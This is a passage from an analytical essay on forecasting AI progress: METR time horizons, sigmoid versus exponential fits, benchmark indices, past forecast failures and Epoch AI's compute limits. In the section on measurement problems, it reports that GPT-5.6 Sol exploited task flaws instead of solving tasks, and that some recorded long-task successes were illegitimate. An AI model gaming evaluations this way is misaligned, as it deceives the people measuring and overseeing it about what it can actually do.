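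Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They say the comparison is not rigorous, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not make their own. But they also write that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods, and their conclusion describes growth as plateauing or possibly linear. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract repeats the earlier claims, calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and mentions no later models.

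### What the next models did

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the older suite. That is slightly above the likely ceiling of the sigmoid, and Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models. This measurement alone could not have refuted the fit, because its 95 percent interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

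Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists the later measurements. The table also shows the 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
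| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

These values include a correction that METR made in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. They come from the newer suite, so comparing them with the fitted ceiling requires adjusting it. If the newer tasks raised the ceiling by 55 percent, as they raised GPT-5's horizon, it would be about five to seven hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is well above that, but its interval starts at 5.3 hours, which is within the adjusted range. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, above even the adjusted ceiling.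 A plateau at the height of the simple sigmoid is therefore very unlikely.

METR's original exponential also forecast poorly. Ge and colleagues were right that it was fragile, but it grew too slowly. Doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes gives about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee similarly writes that the trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that their own forecasts from only a month earlier already seemed much too conservative.

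Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he ranks their fit first in a "hall of fame" of misjudged sigmoids, ahead of forecasts about solar power and birth rates, and shows that the next model to appear did not fit their curve. He concludes that a trend need not bend when somebody analyses it. This is fair criticism of an inflection point dated to June 2025, but less fair to the paper as a whole, because Ge and colleagues had disclaimed any forecast. A few months of data also don't count against the idea that growth depends on a supply of breakthroughs, because someone who holds that view can say that another breakthrough arrived.

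METR discusses sigmoids only in general terms and does not name Ge and colleagues. In the Q&A section of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says a logistic curve fits poorly because growth shows no sign of slowing. But a logistic curve with a very distant ceiling would fit just as well, so METR's other argument, that early data do not determine the ceiling, is stronger.

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, objects that METR has never stated which measurements would make it give up the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. The record partly supports this, since the doubling time has ranged from 196 to 89 days while the exponential has stayed. He recommends a model from the study of financial bubbles in which growth accelerates towards a critical date, with pauses that come closer and closer together. If the date passes without a break in the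 trend, the model has failed. Runchey hasn't fitted it himself and thinks METR's series is too short for its seven parameters. His demand is still reasonable, and METR could meet it with a simple exponential by announcing, for instance, that it will abandon the 131-day trend if no model reaches a given horizon by a given date.

### A plateau in the instrument

A chart can also flatten because the test has run out of hard tasks. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people have completed only 5 under timed conditions, so most of these lengths are estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

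The estimated horizons of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks of under 15 minutes. When METR replaced these failures with successes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell because a logistic curve can accommodate failures on easy tasks only by sloping gently. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop steeply, so it crossed 50 percent sooner.

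Excluding publicly available tasks, another reasonable choice, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Noise in the task lengths may also greatly inflate the best models' horizons, because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

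The 80 percent horizon stays within the range of the suite for longer. For Mythos Preview it is 3.1 hours, a length at which the suite has more tasks. In the table, it changes little from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then more than triples with Mythos Preview. In March 2026, a month before that increase, the 80 percent horizon could have looked like it had reached a plateau.

Cheating is a separate problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, exploited flaws in some tasks instead of solving them as intended. Metavert gives the three results that METR published:

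| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

Compared with Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, the first figure looks like a decline, the second like rapid growth and the third like explosive growth. METR regards none of them as robust. The problem affects more than one model. In an earlier METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

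No later measurement has settled the matter. METR's last logged update is from 8 May 2026, and its data file still had no newer model on 6 October. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Because the list is incomplete, the lack of points after May is not evidence for or against a slowdown.

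### How to plot "at least 16 hours"

"At least 16 hours" is a censored value, meaning a measurement known only to lie beyond a bound. Suppose four successive models have true horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the suite can't measure anything above 16. If an analyst plots the bound as though it were the measurement, the chart shows 8, 16, 16 and 16. The steady doubling then looks like a plateau, and a sigmoid will fit it well. Leaving out the last two models doesn't help, because they are the ones that would show continued growth.

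The usual remedy on a chart is an open symbol at 16 hours with an arrow pointing up. A fitted trend needs a matching change. An exact measurement tells the fitting procedure how probable that particular value is under a proposed curve. A censored one should contribute the probability of any value above the bound:

P(h > 16) = 1 − F(16)

F(16) is the probability, under the proposed curve, that the horizon is 16 hours or less. A curve that passes through 40 hours is then not penalized for missing 16, but a curve that levels off at 5 hours is penalized heavily.

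The 16-hour lower bound for Mythos Preview is itself uncertain. The interval extends down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon may be less than 16. A chart should add a line from the arrow down to 8.5 hours and note that METR's point estimate of 17.4 hours lies outside the range it trusts. The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things, so they should appear as separate, labelled points with no trend line through any of them.

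### Joining many tests into one scale

Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, saturate within a few years or even months, after which they cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to get round this by combining many tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses their method. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

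score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent.

The method depends on models having taken overlapping sets of tests. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and models B and C a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. When strong models all score close to 100 percent on the easy test, the hard one can still separate them. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks this way. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

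A straight line on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Among models with both measures, Ho and colleagues found that each fixed increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. If the index rose 0.55 units a year, time horizons would grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. Whether AI capabilities are "increasing exponentially" depends on the measure used, although a real plateau would flatten both curves.

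The index extends the range of capability that can be measured, but that range still has an upper limit. If a model scores close to 100 percent on every available test, its capability could be slightly or far above the difficulty of the hardest one. The index therefore keeps needing new tests, and their difficulty is the least certain part of the scale. Few models do well on new tests at first, so Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate how difficult the newest ones are. Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Anthropic's models do better than the index predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so adding or dropping a few tests can change which company appears to lead.

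## How have forecasts that assumed a peak, or none, fared?

Like Ge and colleagues, earlier forecasters expected trends to level off too early. They did so with oil production, and with solar power and birth rates, the other two entries in Alexander's "hall of fame". Others have made the opposite mistake and extended a trend that was about to slow or had already slowed.

### Peaks called too early

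In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. US production did peak in 1970 and then declined for decades, until shale oil lifted it above the old record. World production did not peak as predicted, and it kept rising while researchers published new predictions of an imminent peak. Sandberg and colleagues plot these later predictions, which they took from a Wikipedia list.

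These forecasters had plenty of data and correctly assumed that the amount of oil in the ground is finite. Production must therefore peak at some point, but the date depends on how much oil is worth extracting, which changes with prices and drilling technology.

The chart's median line drops each forecast once its date has passed and events have disproved it, so the line would move later over time even if nobody had learned anything. Some of the predictions did not come from fitted sigmoids, so the failures are stronger evidence against expecting an early peak than against using fitted sigmoids to find it.

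Epidemic forecasts can be checked sooner. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted COVID-19 would peak in late October 2020, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the number of cases had already reached at least ten times that total.

The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual additions of solar capacity declined steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025, the IEA expected nearly 600 GW to be added that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That is more than six times what the 2018 scenario projected for 2035.

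*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a blog post about a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, points out that each edition of the projections started from the latest, higher level of installations and then held that level roughly constant.

Policy changes only partly excuse the IEA's low projections. Its main scenario projected the effects of policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments later did more. But the IEA's five-year forecast for renewable energy was also too low. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, the agency expected in 2020 that 1,092 GW of new renewable capacity would be added between 2022 and 2026. Two years later, it expected about 1,920 GW for the same period.

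Alexander's account of solar therefore holds up, apart from details. "WEO" stands for *World Energy Outlook*, not "World Energy Organization", as he writes. He also writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, which may not last. In 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast and said that yearly additions would dip slightly between 2026 and 2028. In its 2025 outlook, additions average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, which is again close to a flat line from the present level. The IEA's record is a reason to doubt this forecast, but yearly additions will stop growing at some point.

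Birth rates are a more mixed case. Alexander writes that the United Nations (UN) keeps expecting falling birth rates to level off in countries where they then keep falling. For some countries, the UN was even further off because it expected birth rates to recover. The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* reports that UN demographers stopped forecasting a recovery for countries such as Italy, Japan and South Korea after it repeatedly failed to happen. They then expected South Korea's population to fall from 51 million to 30 million by 2100.

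However, the evidence for a general failure comes partly from how people choose their examples. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections since 2010 with what happened in six countries, chosen because their birth rates had fallen by the largest fraction between 2010 and 2019. Any forecaster would look too cautious when judged on the steepest declines.

The UN has projected world population much more accurately. Our World in Data finds that most of the UN's past projections, including some from the 1960s, were close to the latest estimates. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) put the error of a 40-year-old world projection at 4 percent, with larger errors for single countries and for the very young and the very old. Errors for different countries partly cancel in a world total. Most of the people counted in a 20-year projection are already alive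 when it is made, so a wrong birth rate takes decades to show in the total. According to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), the UN's 2024 projection for world population in 2100 was 6 percent, or 700 million people, lower than its projection a decade earlier.

### Growth extended too far

Nuclear power is an older example of expected progress that failed to arrive, and it shows that optimists, too, can repeat the same mistake for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites a finding that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Most new technologies become cheaper, but the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants generally rose two- or threefold. The US Department of Energy once set a target of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour,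 while the price agreed for Hinkley Point, a plant under construction in Britain, was about 14 cents.

In AI, the best-known case is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis usually cited as "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. It made no firm forecast. It wrote that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident this one would soon stop. It thought the trend could last several more years.

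The slowdown had probably begun by then. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, covers models that were among the ten largest when released. It dates the slowdown to around the start of 2018, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019, and estimates that training compute has since grown 4.2-fold a year, doubling about every 5.8 months.

The gap between doubling every 3.4 months and doubling every 5.8 months widens quickly. The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates for three language models with two extrapolations. One starts from GPT-3 and grows fourfold a year. The other follows OpenAI's trend line, which had reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, when GPT-3 appeared.

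| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Fourfold a year from GPT-3 | OpenAI's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3 × 10^23 | – | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

OpenAI's line is almost 90 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 200 times too high for Gemini Ultra. The fourfold line does well partly because Epoch AI chose its rate after seeing these models. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Extrapolating at those rates gives between about 0.4 and 3.5 times GPT-4's actual compute, still far closer than OpenAI's line.

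OpenAI's last data point, AlphaGo Zero, helps explain the steep slope. The system learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and most of its compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI treats it as an outlier that makes growth look faster before its release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that developers before 2018 were catching up with existing hardware and then had to build large dedicated clusters, which takes longer.

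Others soon predicted that the same trend would break. In *AI and Compute*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost of staying on OpenAI's trend line. If the price of compute stayed constant, a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not already.

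They were right that the old growth rate was unsustainable, and their reasoning was good because it used a fact from outside the curve, the size of the economy. Their forecast of what would come next has been less accurate. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought that progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on "simply scaling-up compute usage". CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is about half the old rate but still amounts to a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

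### Why a list of failures is a poor guide

Alexander's list of famous failures cannot establish that forecasters nearly always call the peak too early, because people rarely chart the forecasts that came true. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a peer-reviewed review of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, according to pv magazine. The IEA's famously wrong solar projections appeared in the same outlooks.

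Counting failures is also misleading when forecasters repeat themselves. Suppose a trend runs for 20 years and then stops. Someone who predicts every year that it will stop within twelve months is wrong 19 times and right once, while someone who always predicts another year of growth has the opposite record. Neither knows anything about the trend, and their scores reflect only how long it lasted. For the same reason, twenty failed solar projections are closer to one repeated mistake than to twenty separate ones.

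The scores do contain some information. In any given year, most long trends continue, so continued growth is a sensible default for a forecast one year ahead. But a planner may care most about the year in which the trend ends.

### Testing every forecast

A fairer test is to make forecasts by a fixed rule, for many technologies and every possible starting date, and score them all. Farmer and Lafond did this by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. Hindcasting means going back to a past year, hiding the later data and forecasting them.

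Their rule is simple. Take the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the last m years and assume that it will continue. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5 and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To predict the errors, they assumed that the cost follows a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock. Shocks never wear off in this model. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

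E² = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from new shocks that pile up after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it becomes the larger of the two as soon as τ exceeds m, when a forecaster looks further ahead than back. With m = 5, the typical error is 2.9 times the one-year error after 5 years, 5 times after 10 years and 9 times after 20 years.

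The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon in nearly the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond added this effect to the formula, it matched the errors closely.

For solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, they forecast a continued fall of about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. By their formula, the 2030 median is about 15 cents and the 95 percent range is roughly 2 cents to $1.20. The range is wide even though they used 33 years of price changes.

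Farmer and Lafond's results on the two kinds of error differ from the famous cases. They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted, so the average mistake was to extend the trend too far. The evidence for this is thinner because few of the data series are long enough.

The selection of technologies probably hides some of that bias. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of the period could not have known which technologies to drop. The test therefore shows how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, but is weaker evidence of how often improvement stops.

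Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The yearly shocks grew by about three quarters of a percentage point for each extra point of yearly improvement. Forecasts became more accurate as m increased, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. METR's time horizons have so far shown the opposite pattern, since the trend since 2019 underestimated the models of early 2026. A trend fitted to the last two years may be closer to the current pace, but the formula implies that errors in its slope dominate any forecast more than two years ahead.

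Knowing more about a technology may not improve forecasts much. An experience curve relates cost to the total number of units produced so far rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that such curves forecast only slightly better than simple extrapolation over time. When one method misses by a lot, the other usually misses in the same direction.

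### Recent forecasts about AI

Few forecasts about advanced AI have come due, and those that have show mixed results. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses human experts by the end of 2027. The group later estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 its estimate was "more like 75%". The scenario was too fast, but far less so than OpenAI's compute trend. However, the group graded its own work, and the scenario's most dramatic acceleration was still ahead.

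Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite error and predicted too little progress. Their median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, has scored 33 percent. This is only one benchmark, and AI has improved especially fast at the skill it measures.

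Forecasts of when general AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but their revisions are informative. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. In forecasts like those on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about five. Someone who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly.

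More recently, between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding version, moved later instead. That could be a correction after an overreaction, or a new mistake. Revisions can also reflect the wording of the question more than the evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same definition can shift expert estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the change between the two surveys.

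Sarma and colleagues regard the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. They want several independent institutions, separate from the companies whose future is being forecast, to routinely compare the predictions of influential models of AI progress with outcomes.

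## How do compute projections show limits on speed and limits on totals?

Lohn and Musser's strongest argument relied on a fact from outside the compute curve, the size of the US economy. Epoch AI has since applied the same reasoning to power stations, chip factories and the supply of text. Its calculations start from the identity that training compute equals speed multiplied by running time.

C = N × s × u × T

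N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and T is the running time in seconds. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision Meta used. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time. They performed about 4 × 10^25, so u was about 40 percent.

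A shortage of chips or electricity limits the speed of training. It limits total compute only if the running time is also limited. Meta's 16,000 chips, for example, could reach 10^29 FLOP if they ran for 500 years.

### Testing the trend against four limits

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow by then. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can obtain 10 to 40 percent of the available power or chips.

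Training Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts of power, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the extra power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Aluminium smelters, which are among the largest industrial users of power, need about 1 GW.

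On the supply side, Epoch AI estimated that US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and assumed it would grow by 15 percent a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. It set aside 60 GW for other uses, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company holds a third of that and devotes 80 percent of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 GW, enough for the trend to continue.

The 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on how fast capacity is assumed to grow. Growth of 10 percent a year would leave about 11 GW for AI, while 20 percent would leave about 59 GW. Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 30 percent achievable, which helps explain the wide range for a run spread over several sites.

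| Constraint | What it limits | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | Speed | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | Speed | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Speed | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Total | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Speed | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

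Latency is the delay as data move through and between chips. Training runs in steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. Extra chips let a step process more data at once, but beyond a certain amount the additional data hardly improve the model. A large model therefore needs a minimum number of steps, and latency sets a minimum time for each step, whatever the budget.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit training runs, followed by chips. This figure is the trend's value for 2030, not an estimate of the largest possible run. The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are below it, so growth could still fall short of the trend. The lowest of the four limits determines the largest possible run, so looking at each range separately makes a run of this size seem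 more likely to be feasible than it is. If each constraint had an independent 80 percent chance of permitting the run, for example, the chance that all four would permit it would be 41 percent.

The estimates also apply only to 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year after that, it would pass the top of the range for power in less than two years and the top of the range for data in about five. Those aren't forecasts of a peak, since the supply of power and chips would keep growing too. The finding that nothing has to stop the trend before 2030 also doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

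### From feasible to expected

The 2024 study largely left aside whether anyone would pay for such a run. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI assumed by default that growth would continue and estimated that clusters for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP. It thought investors might accept this cost because AI developers' revenue had been tripling each year. It also worried less about data than before, since developers can use computing power to generate material for training models to reason.

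Epoch AI estimates that total installed computing capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows faster, at four- to fivefold a year. This can continue for a while because a leading run uses only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. If runs stopped getting longer and the difference had to come from a larger share of the world's chips, that share would roughly double every year and reach 100 percent in about five and a half years. Long before then, a developer would have to outbid everyone else who wants chips.

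Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) contains a similar calculation for everything the leading developers do with their chips, including research and serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and each new generation of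 chips is better than the last.

Growth in the world's supply of computing capacity has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. A pause would look the same as the approach to a ceiling at this stage, as it did in the early epidemic data.

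### Bigger projects take longer

A chart can also show a speed limit by bending the curve gradually. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI did this with lead times, the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. Because returns are so uncertain, investors will probably increase spending in stages rather than spend a trillion dollars at once. They would see how each generation of products sells before paying for the next, and they would have to wait longer for bigger stages.

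A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment usually requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $300 billion the chip industry would need new factories, which Epoch AI estimates would take four to five years. Spending grows tenfold four times between $30 million and $300 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about a year on average.

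OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and Epoch AI estimated that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035.

The five-year delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate but gives no formula, and near the end of the article it mentions eight months per step instead of a year. The claim that the cluster will be delayed is therefore better supported than the date. The adjusted curve also has no ceiling, because if each tenfold step takes a year longer than the one before, growth keeps slowing but never stops.

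Spending has not slowed so far. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's index of its research, includes a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth assumed in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument could still be right, because most projects costing hundreds of billions, which would require the industry to build new factories, are still to come. Epoch AI also applied the argument only to a developer's total stock of chips. It thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted more of their chips to training.

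### How long can a training run last?

The running time T has its own limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that very long runs are a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms.

Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed release date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years before that date, using the technology of the time. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, the value of the run is proportional to

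L × g^(−L)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is highest when L = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so g is about 4.05. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate.

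Epoch AI then estimates when training runs will reach that length. It repeatedly resamples its data on past models, refits the growth trend in training time, draws new values for the other inputs and records when the trend reaches the limit. The resulting probability distribution has a median of May 2027, and 90 percent of the results fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

Such a distribution gives a range of possible curves. If developers don't compensate by adding chips faster, the annual growth factor of training compute falls by a factor of 1.4 once the limit binds. If the limit binds in May 2027, compute at the end of 2030 would be 3.4 times lower than on the old trend. It would be about 6 times lower with the earliest date in the interval and 1.5 times lower with the latest. Each curve bends sharply at a different date, so averaging them produces a gentle slowdown over several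 years that represents none of them well.

The choice of limit matters at least as much as the statistics. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which appears on a preview copy of its website, uses a one-year limit instead of nine months. The training compute of leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that the same clusters could have supplied in a full year has grown only 3.2-fold, because the second figure excludes the effect of longer runs. The gap therefore closes by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the two trends meet in March 2029, with a 90 percent interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

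After that date, training compute could grow only as fast as the lower line, so its doubling time would rise from 5.3 to 7.2 months. Two years later it would have grown about tenfold instead of 23-fold. The curve would have a visible kink but would still be far from flat. (The preview also puts growth in the computing power used for leading models at 2.4-fold a year and does not reconcile this with the 3.2. At 2.4 the slowdown would be sharper.)

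The interval of less than three years looks more precise than it is, because it leaves out uncertainty about the one-year limit. Epoch AI calculates that if runs could last three years, the lines would meet in 2031, with an 80 percent interval from 2028 to 2039. The published estimate, which limits runs to about nine months, has a median of 2027. Epoch AI also says that developers might train for longer than a year if they expected algorithms and chips to improve more slowly. The limit on running time therefore depends on the expected pace of progress.

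### A stock of text that might run out

Data are the clearest case of a limit on totals. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the web pages search engines index contain about 500 trillion words of unique text, and expected that amount to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. Developers can also reuse text, though much of it is of poor quality. Allowing for these factors, Epoch AI estimated a supply of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a 50-fold range.

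Expressed as training compute, the range is more than 3,000-fold. A common rule of thumb explains most of the difference. Developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and each token requires about six operations per parameter. With D tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and the total is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

This gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP for 400 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's 6 × 10^28. Twice as much text allows four times as much compute, so a fixed stock of text limits compute less tightly than it seems to.

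The date when the stock of text will run out is much less uncertain than the size of the stock, as long as use keeps growing exponentially. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI reports that training datasets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, use would grow from the low end of the 50-fold range to the high end in about four years. If growth slows, the date becomes harder to predict, because the same stock lasts much longer.

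Training compute could keep rising as before even if developers ran out of new text, because they could repeat old text or generate their own. They would gain less from each operation, though, so the limit might appear first on a chart of capability.

### Legal thresholds and the number of models above them

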